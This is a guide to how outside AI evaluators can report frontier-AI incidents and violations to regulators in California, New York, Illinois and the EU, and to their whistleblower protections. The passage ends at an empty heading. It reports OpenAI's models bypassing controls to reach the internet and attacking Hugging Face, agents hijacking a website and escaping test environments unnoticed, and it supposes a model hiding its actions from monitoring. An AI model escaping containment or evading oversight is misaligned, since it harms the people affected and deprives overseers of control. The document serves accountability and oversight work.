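In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group based its case on OpenAI's framework, which required models with "high" cybersecurity risk to have special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage of safety research. OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category but didn't appear to have added the safeguards before release.

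OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that the Midas Project had misread it. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

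Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's good faith would not excuse it, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements. If the court preferred OpenAI's reading, the case would depend on how autonomous the model was. The Midas Project had to rely mainly on public documents, but an outside evaluator could have helped by testing the model. Tests showing that GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long periods would have undermined OpenAI's defence even under OpenAI's own reading.

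The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It hasn't publicly announced a decision on the allegation since. Evaluators who send evidence to the office can expect the same silence, which doesn't necessarily mean the office has dropped the matter.

### What covered employees can report

A developer's covered employees can report a wider range of findings to the Attorney General under SB 53. The table compares their reporting channel with the ones open to outsiders.

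| | Outsider's report to Cal OES | Outsider's complaint to the Attorney General | Covered employee's report to the Attorney General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable findings | Critical safety incidents | Breaches of SB 53 or other laws | Breaches of SB 53, and specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk |
| Must the office review it? | No | No | No |
| Can the office sue? | No | Yes | Yes, if there is a breach |
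| Exempt from records requests? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Included in SB 53's yearly totals? | Only if Cal OES reviews it | No | Only if the Attorney General reviews it |

The main difference is that a covered employee can report a danger before any incident or breach. An evaluator whose test shows a catastrophic risk could therefore share the result with a covered employee, such as a member of the developer's safety team. The employee can then report the danger if they have reasonable cause to believe it is specific and substantial.

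Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on the investigation, and normally share these reports with the company's officers and directors every quarter. Outside evaluators have no right to use this internal channel. The bill's drafters deliberately left them out of its employee protections, as shown by the Assembly analysis, which lists the removal of contractors among the amendments. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises the law for excluding contractors, consultants and external auditors, who may know as much about a risk as staff do.

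### The Hugging Face attack and the limits of incident reporting

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was the first major test of SB 53's incident rules. The state said the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The article adds that SB 53 also didn't cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

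The state's conclusion is easy to understand for the kinds of incident that require harm. The attack exposed some customer data, but there were no reports of deaths, injuries or anything close to $1 billion in damage. The deception category is harder to rule out, because OpenAI's models had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet, which might count as deceiving the developer. But they did so during cybersecurity evaluations, and lawyers could argue about whether those tests were designed to elicit that behaviour. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) found it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered mandatory reporting in California, New York or Illinois.

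Cal OES decides which public reports to read, so the state's position matters more to outsiders than the unsettled legal question. If an evaluator reports an escape from a test environment similar to the Hugging Face attack, the office may well decide that it doesn't qualify. The report should therefore explain how the event differs from that attack. For example, the model may have hidden its actions from the developer's monitoring during ordinary work.

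The definition may change. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the Governor had been wrong to veto Wiener's broader bill two years earlier. The Governor's September order for new AI safety rules revives parts of that bill, according to Kuang.

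### The Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated the Hugging Face attack even though the state considered it below SB 53's reporting threshold. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI and said the department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

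Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he alleges violations of the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. He is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, repay any money it obtained improperly and give up any resulting profits. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. At that rate, the penalties for 400 violations would equal the maximum for a single violation of SB 53, although courts can count many violations in one course of conduct.

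Part of the case concerns contradictions that an outside evaluator might notice. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests were under strict control and constant oversight, while its agents were escaping the test environment unnoticed. It also alleges that OpenAI violated its own internal policies. According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27.

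OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, the company also said that it had cooperated constructively with the Attorney General. The complaint, however, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. The court hasn't yet decided which account is right.

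The dispute over documents suggests that an evaluator's records could be valuable to the Attorney General. A contractor who watched a model escape a test environment may have notes and messages that the developer has not handed over. The contractor may need legal advice before sharing them, but can safely assume the office is interested in the subject.

The lawsuit also bears on the Institute for Law & AI's view that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless a developer has broken the law. A public nuisance claim doesn't require a breach of a specific AI safety rule. If the lawsuit succeeds, the Attorney General will have a way to act on dangerous testing that SB 53 doesn't prohibit. If it fails, evaluators will have more reason to look for a false statement or a broken commitment.

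There is no public record of a penalty under SB 53 itself. Cal OES doesn't appear to have published any figures on incident reports either, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has used the public form. The first yearly reports from Cal OES and the Attorney General, both due on 1 January 2027, should give some indication. The Attorney General's will include only reports from covered employees, so it won't show how many outside evaluators have complained that developers made false statements or failed to follow their own frameworks.

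### If a federal reporting standard replaces California's

SB 53 lets developers follow a federal incident reporting standard instead of California's if Cal OES has designated one. The standard must be at least substantially equivalent to California's and must aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. It can be a law, a regulation or a guidance document, and it doesn't have to require reports to California. Cal OES is not known to have designated one.

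To use this option, a developer must declare its intent to Cal OES. Meeting the federal standard then counts as complying with California's incident-reporting rules. Failing to meet it violates SB 53, so even voluntary federal guidance would bind a developer that had made the declaration. The developer can later withdraw the declaration, and Cal OES must cancel the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

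The public portal would stay open, because these provisions change only what developers have to do. Cal OES could still choose whether to review a public report. But if developers sent their own reports only to a federal agency, public reports could become the office's main source of information about incidents at those companies. Telling the developer about an incident would also no longer guarantee that Cal OES reviewed a report on it.

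An evaluator who suspects that a developer failed to report an incident would have to check which standard applied. SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES or the developer to publish the declaration, so the evaluator may not be able to find out. In that case, the complaint to the Attorney General should give the date the developer learned of the incident and ask the office to check the deadline under both standards.

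## Reporting in New York and Illinois from January 2027

From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois must let any member of the public report a critical safety incident, as California already does. Their forms will cover the same four items as California's, and neither state has to review public reports. But both states give developers much less time to report an incident than California does and involve the Attorney General more closely.

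| | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets up the incident form | DIGIT | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which must consult the Attorney General |
| Who may review a public report | DIGIT | The Agency and the Attorney General |
| Developer's deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
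| First yearly report on incidents | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

### What DIGIT can do with a public report

New York's reporting rules are in section 1422 of the General Business Law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's text of the law, *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), requires DIGIT to review incident reports from developers and allows it to review those from the public.

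DIGIT may pass an incident report to "other governmental entities", taking into account factors such as the incident's severity and any continuing risk. In California and Illinois, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before passing on a report. DIGIT may consider those risks but doesn't have to, so it can share reports more freely.

DIGIT must also consider sending incident reports, including those from the public, to the Attorney General "as appropriate". An evaluator could argue that DIGIT must therefore read at least enough of each report to decide whether to forward it. But DIGIT could reply that the law expressly lets it leave public reports unread, so it is safer for the evaluator to send the evidence to the Attorney General as well.

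As in California, neither developers nor evaluators can use a public records request to obtain incident reports. In New York, this restriction also applies to reports that DIGIT passes on.

### The 72-hour deadline

A developer in New York must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough facts to reasonably believe that it did. The second condition is useful to evaluators because they can supply those facts.

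In the earlier example, an embedded evaluator finds a deception incident in ordinary logs and emails the developer's head of safety on 1 March 2027. In California the developer would have until 16 March to report the incident. In New York it would have until 4 March if the email contained enough facts for a reasonable belief that the incident had occurred. The developer couldn't extend the deadline by starting a long internal review.

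An email that only mentions "something odd in the logs" probably wouldn't start the 72 hours. The evaluator should include the relevant log entries and explain how the event meets each of the four conditions for a deception incident.

The RAISE Act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. This is harder to show for an internal model than for a chatbot that New Yorkers use, so a report about an internal model should mention any link to the state, such as a New York office whose staff use the model.

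### Penalties in New York

New York's Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer on the same four grounds as in California. The amending bill published by the New York State Senate caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Suppose a developer fails to report an incident, misleads the public about how it manages that risk, and breaks its framework. The maximum penalty would be $7 million if a court treated the second and third violations as subsequent violations. The Act doesn't specify whether violations in the same lawsuit can count as subsequent, so the developer might argue for a lower maximum. California's maximum for these three violations would be $3 million.

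The RAISE Act leaves existing law in place, so the Attorney General can still use New York's general ban on deceptive business practices, which has no computing or revenue threshold. An evaluator with evidence that a smaller developer misled the public should therefore cite that ban as well.

Under one clause, the Act doesn't prevent a large developer from arguing that someone else was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. If an outside firm tested a model that later caused a disaster, the developer could blame the firm's testing. The firm couldn't owe a penalty under the Act, but it would want records of what it tested and what it warned about.

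DIGIT itself can impose penalties only for registration failures, for example $1,000 for each day that a large developer fails to file its disclosure statement. The Act gives it no express power to test a model or demand evidence about an incident. But large developers must name three contacts, including one to receive questions from government, so DIGIT can quickly ask a developer about a public report.

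### What DIGIT's rules could add for evaluators

Section 1429 lets DIGIT adopt rules to implement the Act. DIGIT may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, including requirements to share information after an incident and to send DIGIT the developer's framework. California's SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES a comparable power to add to developers' duties.

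DIGIT could use this power to make the public channel more useful. It could promise to acknowledge every report, allow anonymous reports, or set itself a deadline for deciding whether to review a report. It could also require developers to send it the full reports of their outside evaluators, as signatories of the EU's code of practice must do where such reports exist. DIGIT would then learn of a dangerous test result even when the result isn't a critical safety incident.

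DIGIT's rules can't change the Act's definition of a critical safety incident, and they probably can't protect evaluators from retaliation, because the Act contains no such protection. A broader role in examining models would probably need new legislation. According to StateScoop, the proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would give regulators more authority to scrutinise model development and might limit the computing resources that AI companies use.

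New York agencies normally have to invite public comments before adopting a rule. In their comments, evaluation firms could ask for a confidential channel for test results and explain which findings the incident form leaves out.

### How ready New York is

DIGIT opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, but only for large developers to register. The blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the Department of Financial Services as saying that the public can report incidents "once in effect", meaning once the law applies. The portal is behind a login, and there is no public sign that the reporting form existed by early December, so evaluators should look for it on the department's website in January.

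The office is also very new. In September, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that Marc Gilman would become the office's deputy director and oversee the rollout of the Act. Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT may have little time for public reports in its first months, when it must also handle registrations and developers' quarterly risk summaries. It probably won't depend entirely on the state budget, however, because large developers must pay the cost of administering the Act.

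The Attorney General's new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) will lead enforcement. EconoTimes reported in November that the unit was still hiring. It will also handle consumer privacy, digital scams, online safety, and state laws on chatbots and intimate images, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Because the unit will provide technical expertise to other investigators in the office, it will probably have staff who can understand a test report.

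Evaluators can already report through the New York Attorney General's whistleblower portal, without waiting for either office to finish preparing. The Attorney General publicised the portal to AI workers in September. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, employees "and others" with information about possible violations can use it, anonymously if they wish.

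This portal is more useful than the incident form for most outside evaluators, because reports go to the office that can sue and aren't limited to critical safety incidents. For example, an evaluator could use it in January to report that a developer had made a false safety statement. A developer can't violate the RAISE Act before it takes effect, so a report about a statement from December 2026 should show whether the developer repeated it in 2027.

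### A proposal to share reports between states

An evaluator who reports to New York can't assume that California or Illinois will see the report. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states securely exchange confidential frontier AI safety reports, without passing a new law, through a platform that financial regulators already have.

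Narayan's main concern is models that developers use internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face mostly involved copies of an unreleased OpenAI model. New York requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and section 1422 lets DIGIT pass on both these summaries and incident reports.

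New York is well placed to start such an arrangement, because DIGIT is part of a financial regulator and "other governmental entities" seems to include regulators in other states. The Illinois and California laws are narrower. The Illinois Act lets officials send incident reports to the General Assembly, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate State agencies", which probably means Illinois agencies, and California's wording is similar. It might therefore be easier for New York to send information to the other two states than to receive it from them.

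A report that New York shares with another state may also not stay confidential. New York's exemption protects the report from requests under New York's records law, but the receiving state applies its own rules. Illinois exempts any incident report "submitted" to its Agency or Attorney General, which may cover a report from DIGIT. California exempts reports submitted under SB 53, so it is less clear that its exemption would protect a report from another state.

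Narayan's article is a proposal, and New York isn't known to have adopted it. Evaluators should keep filing separately in each state where a finding qualifies. They can mention the other filings in each report so the offices know whom to contact.

### The Illinois incident form

Illinois law requires the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security ("the Agency") to set up a form that a developer "or a member of the public" can use to report incidents. An outside evaluator can therefore file a report without any link to the developer.

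The Agency and the Attorney General must both review developers' reports, and both may review reports from the public. The Attorney General can therefore read an outsider's incident report without a referral from another office. But the Act doesn't state that everything the public enters in the Agency's form automatically reaches the Attorney General, so evaluators should send a copy to both offices.

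A developer must report an incident to both offices within 72 hours. As in New York, a detailed email from an evaluator to the developer can start that 72-hour period.

The Act sets no separate date for the form to be ready, so it may not be online in early January. If it isn't, sending both offices a letter with the same four items would at least put the incident on record. As in the other states, an evaluator should report an imminent danger to life to the police or another emergency authority first.

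### What the Illinois auditor checks

The annual audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer if that is later. The developer must have hired an auditor by then. The Act doesn't set a deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that hires AI researchers could qualify. An evaluation firm might already have the technical staff but still need to show that it can conduct a proper audit. The Act doesn't require auditors to have a licence.

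The Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a "financial interest" in each other but doesn't define the term. The ban clearly covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It is less clear whether the ban covers a firm that the developer also pays to test its models. In ordinary auditing, the term usually refers to investments and loans rather than fees for services. On that reading, a testing firm could become the auditor and judge how the developer had handled the firm's own results. The firm would have to disclose any conflicts of interest in its report.

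The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't expressly let the auditor test the model, though an auditor could argue that a test was necessary to check a particular commitment.

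The audit report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and public statements;
- any material deviations from those rules, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority;
- the people who carried out the audit, and how the auditor manages conflicts of interest;
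- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed.

The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results.

The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the Act, but the duty to report incidents is in section 15. The auditor therefore doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every critical safety incident. An unreported incident could still appear in the audit if the developer failed to follow the incident procedures in its framework.

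### Who receives the audit report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Agency and the Attorney General.

Under the Illinois Act, the developer must send the two offices the redacted copy whether or not they ask for it, and a separate clause gives them access on request. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Act, states that the developer must give them a copy "upon request", which is only part of the rule.

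It is unclear what access on request adds, because that access is also subject to redactions. It might let officials ask for a less redacted version. The Act gives them no express right to the complete report, but it exempts from public records requests "any unredacted version" that the two offices hold, so legislators evidently expected that the offices might obtain one. The Attorney General could try to get the complete report through an investigation, and the developer must keep it for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

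The developer chooses what to redact, but it must follow the same limits as for its other published documents, so it can't remove a finding just because it is embarrassing. Auditors can make improper redactions harder by stating each conclusion separately from the sensitive evidence for it. A sentence such as "the company released the model without a safeguard that its framework required" normally reveals no trade secret.

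### Whether the auditor may go to the state directly

The Illinois Act does not require the auditor to report to the state, even after finding a serious violation. The auditor gives its report to the developer, and the developer sends it on. By comparison, federal securities law requires a public company's auditor who discovers certain illegal acts to report them to the Securities and Exchange Commission if the company's board fails to act and to notify the Commission itself.

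The Act doesn't expressly forbid direct contact either. As a member of the public, an auditor can use the incident form or write to the Attorney General about a violation. The Act also exempts the auditor's notes and work papers from records requests if the state obtains them. This shows that legislators foresaw that these papers might reach officials, but the Act doesn't specify how they would.

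The main obstacle is that the developer may impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor. Before starting work, an auditor should therefore try to get a contract term that allows it to contact the Agency and the Attorney General about violations and dangers. Permission to contact them before the report is finished would be especially useful, because an auditor that discovers an urgent danger in February may not deliver its report until June.

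Other evaluators who think a developer broke its framework can also send evidence to the auditor. The auditor doesn't have to reply, but its report must describe the kind of information it reviewed, so the published copy may show whether the auditor looked at outside evidence.

### The shortage of auditors and standards

Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally refers to standards for auditing financial accounts. Frontier AI safety has no equally settled standards, so two competent auditors could examine the same developer and disagree about whether it had "substantially complied".

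Qualified people without ties to a developer are also scarce, and demand for them may grow quickly. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. However, a company needs only one audit a year, even if it owns several of these models.

The late start partly answers this objection. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay gives the AI safety community roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. California may also help create a market for auditors, because its governor has ordered officials to speed up a system for independent safety audits, according to StateScoop.

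The extra time should be enough for an accountant to learn the simpler parts of the audit, such as checking whether a developer published its framework, updated it on time and gave the responsible staff enough authority. Judging whether a safeguard meets a vague promise to be "appropriate" is much harder. The first audits may depend heavily on the developer's own explanations for such questions, so evidence from outside evaluators could be particularly valuable there.

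### Federal standards that developers may choose

New York and Illinois, like California, let a developer follow a suitable federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, but they differ in what the state would still receive if the developer did so.

In New York, DIGIT may approve a federal standard by regulation. A developer that uses that standard must send DIGIT a copy of every required federal incident report at the same time as it reports to the federal authorities. An evaluator who alerts a developer to an incident can therefore still expect a report to reach DIGIT, if the federal standard covers that kind of incident.

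Illinois has no such rule about copies, and its exemption may be broader. A developer that meets an approved federal standard counts as complying with the Illinois Act to that extent, which could cover the audit as well as incident reporting. But Illinois can approve a federal standard only if it requires independent audits substantially equivalent to those in the Illinois Act, so a federal system based only on incident reports wouldn't qualify.

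In both states, as in California, the public forms would stay open.

### Whether federal law could displace the state laws

Congress could override all three state laws, but had not done so by early December 2026. A coalition of state lawmakers opposes the Great American AI Act because it would override state AI laws. StateScoop reported on 18 November that the bill was still a discussion draft, open for comment before being formally introduced and divided into separate bills. It is therefore very unlikely to stop the New York and Illinois laws from taking effect on 1 January.

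President Trump has also tried to limit state regulation through a December 2025 executive order. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, though StateScoop describes this one as banning states from enforcing their AI laws. According to Spangler, the order created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal policy. The White House told Spangler that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation.

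The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to begin considering a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override state laws. Crowell & Moring doubted in July that such a standard, or another executive order, would survive a court challenge unless Congress had clearly delegated the power. A federal agency can override state law only within the authority Congress has given it, and the commission's main job is to regulate communications.

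A lawsuit is a more realistic threat to parts of the laws. The federal government or a developer could argue that a state is regulating business far outside its borders, or that forcing companies to publish safety documents violates their freedom of speech. StateScoop's November article on the dispute mentions no ruling against any of the three laws, and New York was still preparing to enforce its law.

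Even a successful challenge might leave the reporting channels open, because the New York and Illinois laws both provide that if a court strikes down one part, the rest remains in force. The public forms are probably among the parts least likely to be struck down, since they only let people send information to a state office. But if a court struck down the duty to publish and follow a framework, evaluators would lose one of their best grounds for a complaint to the Attorney General. They would have to base their complaints more on developers' false statements and on the states' general consumer protection laws.

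## Confidentiality agreements and protection from retaliation

An outside evaluator who reports a developer faces three risks. The developer may sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement or for disclosing trade secrets (valuable information a company keeps secret). The evaluator's employer may dismiss them, perhaps to avoid losing the developer as a customer. The developer may also cut off the evaluator's access to its models or stop giving them work.

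American whistleblower laws mostly address dismissal, because they belong to employment law. A federal immunity blocks some trade-secret claims but doesn't mention breach of contract, and almost nothing in American law stops a developer from dropping an evaluation firm. The EU's Whistleblower Directive addresses dismissal, legal claims and lost contracts, but usually only for people who work under EU law.

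The table shows who has protection against retaliation, meaning dismissal or loss of work, after reporting a developer's violation.

| Who reports, and who might retaliate | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer hired by the developer, against the developer | Yes | Only if the law counts the freelancer as an employee | Yes, normally after notifying the developer first | Only if the law counts the freelancer as an employee |
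| Evaluation firm's employee, against the firm | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Evaluation firm's employee, against the developer | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Evaluation firm, against the developer | Yes, if someone who works for it reports | No | No | No |

### Whom the EU Whistleblower Directive protects

Each member state has written the 2019 Directive into national law, so details vary by country. It protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work. Article 4 lists employees, self-employed people, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and anyone working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. An evaluation firm's employee therefore doesn't need a contract with the developer to be protected.

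A university researcher with free access to a model under the code of practice also has a fairly good claim to protection, because the researcher found the problem through work and the developer could retaliate by withdrawing access that the research depends on. Someone who tests a chatbot as a hobby is closer to an ordinary complainant, whom the Directive's preamble excludes because they don't depend on the company for work.

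The Directive also protects legal entities that the reporting person owns, works for or is otherwise connected with through work. If an employee of an evaluation firm reports a developer and the developer cancels the firm's contract in response, the firm can rely on the Directive, because Article 19 lists early cancellation of a contract for services as a form of retaliation. But the reporting person must be a human being, so a firm that files in its own name has no clear protection unless an individual also files. This is another reason for a director or employee to file personally.

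A developer can retaliate more quietly by waiting for the contract to expire and hiring someone else. The Directive lists loss of business as a form of retaliation, so the firm could still complain, but the developer could easily give another explanation, such as a lower bid. The Directive helps by reversing the burden of proof. Once the person shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the developer has to prove it acted for some other reason.

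### What an EU report must contain to qualify

The person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it and that it concerned a breach the Directive covers. They don't have to be right. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model's safeguards fail, and the AI Office later finds that the evaluator's software had connected to an older version of the model. The evaluator is still protected if they had good reason to trust the software, but not if they already knew it had connected to the wrong version.

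The Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. In their guide to the Directive, Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, in breach of Article 55. They add that the Directive also covers attempts to get around the spirit of the law, but that it is unclear whether it covers risks arising only from internal use of a model.

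The AI Office's Whistleblower Tool is open to reports of dangers that breach no rule, but these reports have a weaker claim to protection because the Directive protects only reports about breaches. If evaluators reasonably believe that the provider failed to assess or mitigate systemic risk, they should therefore explain why a dangerous result suggests this.

Article 6(4) of the Directive gives people who report to an EU institution the same protection as those who use a national authority's channel. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so a report to it should qualify. Koivula and Koch, however, expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which could then refer the case to an EU body. It is unclear how well each country has implemented the Directive, and this matters because a national court would normally hear the case. Koivula and Koch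 note that the Commission found in 2024 that several member states needed to improve their protection against retaliation.

Publishing is riskier than reporting. The Directive protects someone who goes public if they first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within three months, or six in exceptional cases. It also protects someone who reasonably believes that there is an imminent danger to the public, or that a report to the authorities would lead to retaliation or be pointless because of collusion. An evaluator who publishes confidential results the same day they file a report may meet none of these conditions.

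### The Directive's effect on confidentiality clauses

Under Article 21, a person who qualifies for protection is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Disclosing trade secrets in such a report is also lawful under Article 21. Article 24 prevents contracts from waiving these rights, so a developer can't avoid them with a stricter clause.

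The word "necessary" limits what the evaluator should send. If an evaluator reports weak protection of a model's weights, the AI Office may need the access list and the dates, but it doesn't need the developer's plans for its next model, even if they are in the same folder.

The Directive also removes liability for obtaining the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in its own right, such as hacking. An embedded evaluator who opens a document with their own login is in a much better position than one who borrows a colleague's password. The Directive preserves lawyer-client confidentiality, so the report should not include a memo from the developer's lawyers.

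These rules are most useful in an EU court. An evaluator in Berlin may have a German employment contract while California law governs their firm's contract with the developer. Koivula and Koch think someone in this position is protected when reporting a breach of EU law. But if the developer sues the firm in San Francisco, the court would first have to decide whether the Directive affects the contract at all.

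### What an evaluator in the United States gets

People outside the EU can use the Whistleblower Tool with the same promise of confidentiality. But AIWI warns that the Directive won't protect a California-based employee from retaliation. AIWI understands this protection to depend on having a contract under EU law, regardless of the evaluator's citizenship.

American law gives little protection to an evaluator who reports a violation of the EU's AI Act to the AI Office in Brussels. California's general whistleblower law protects reports about violations of state or federal rules, which don't include the AI Act. The federal immunity for trade secrets covers disclosures to American officials but not to the AI Office. An evaluator in San Francisco should check whether the same facts also show a violation of American law and, if so, report that to the state Attorney General. They can send the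 AI Office a separate report with less confidential detail.

AIWI suggests that some American insiders may qualify for protection by also reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, if their finding shows that a company materially misled its shareholders. The SEC's rules forbid using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from telling its staff about a possible securities violation. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the federal law on corporate fraud protects employees of a public company's private contractors. So an evaluation firm may be barred from firing an employee who reports that a listed developer deceived investors about safety. A dangerous test result isn't enough for this route unless the company has said something misleading about it to investors.

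### Why California protects employees but not evaluation firms

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) added Labor Code section 1107.1, which forbids developers from retaliating against covered employees who report certain dangers and violations to the Attorney General or a federal authority. It also forbids contracts that prevent those reports. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that evaluation providers get no such protection, even when they help a government investigation.

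The definition of a covered employee refers to "an employee" with certain safety responsibilities but doesn't say who the employer must be. An evaluation firm's employee could argue that the definition covers them and that the developer's confidentiality agreement with the firm is therefore unlawful. A court would probably reject this argument, because other parts of the section, such as the duty to post notices in the developer's own workplaces, imply that covered employees work for the developer. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill.

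A freelancer has a better argument for being the developer's employee. California's Labor Code presumes that someone who provides services for pay is an employee unless the hiring company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing the same kind of work. Some professional and business-to-business services are exempt. A freelancer who has spent a year attacking one developer's models under its direction could well count as its employee. An embedded evaluator who takes no money from the developer could not easily use this rule, because it covers paid work. Evaluators who refuse the developer's money to stay independent may therefore have less legal protection than those who accept it.

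### Whether an evaluation firm may fire an employee who reports a developer

Most outside evaluators have an employer, and California's older whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects employees in every industry. Under the text published by FindLaw, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for giving a government agency information that the employee has reasonable cause to believe discloses a violation of state or federal law. The section doesn't require the employer to be the violator, and in *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a California appeal court read it as covering reports of wrongdoing by people other than the employer.

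An evaluation firm in California may not fire an employee for telling the Attorney General that a developer broke SB 53, or have an internal policy that forbids such reports. If the firm retaliates, the employee can sue, and the firm may owe a further penalty of up to $10,000.

This protection has two gaps. First, an employee who reports an alarming capability is protected only if they also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke a law. Second, section 1102.5 doesn't apply to action against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. If a firm's employee attaches a developer's secret training methods to a complaint, the firm may argue that it fired them for revealing trade secrets. The safest first report describes the violation and leaves out technical secrets that the Attorney General can demand later. Section 1107.1 has no equivalent exception, so it protects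 a developer's covered employees better on this point.

Section 1102.5 doesn't normally stop a developer from ending an evaluator's access, because the developer is usually not the evaluator's employer. Embedded evaluators may be able to argue that the developer counts as one. The section's definition of "employer" includes certain employers at shared worksites and a "client employer", roughly a business that uses workers supplied by another company for its usual work. A developer that provides the desk and controls the building might fall into one of these groups. But an independent evaluator would have to argue that they were, in effect, doing the developer's usual work, which is in tension with their independence.

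Some developers may decide not to test these questions. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's advice to employers, points to California's broad definitions of "employee" and its rules on joint employers, and suggests that AI developers also review their contracts with third parties. Evaluators can cite this advice when negotiating a contract clause that permits reports.

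### New York's rules on contractors and prior notice

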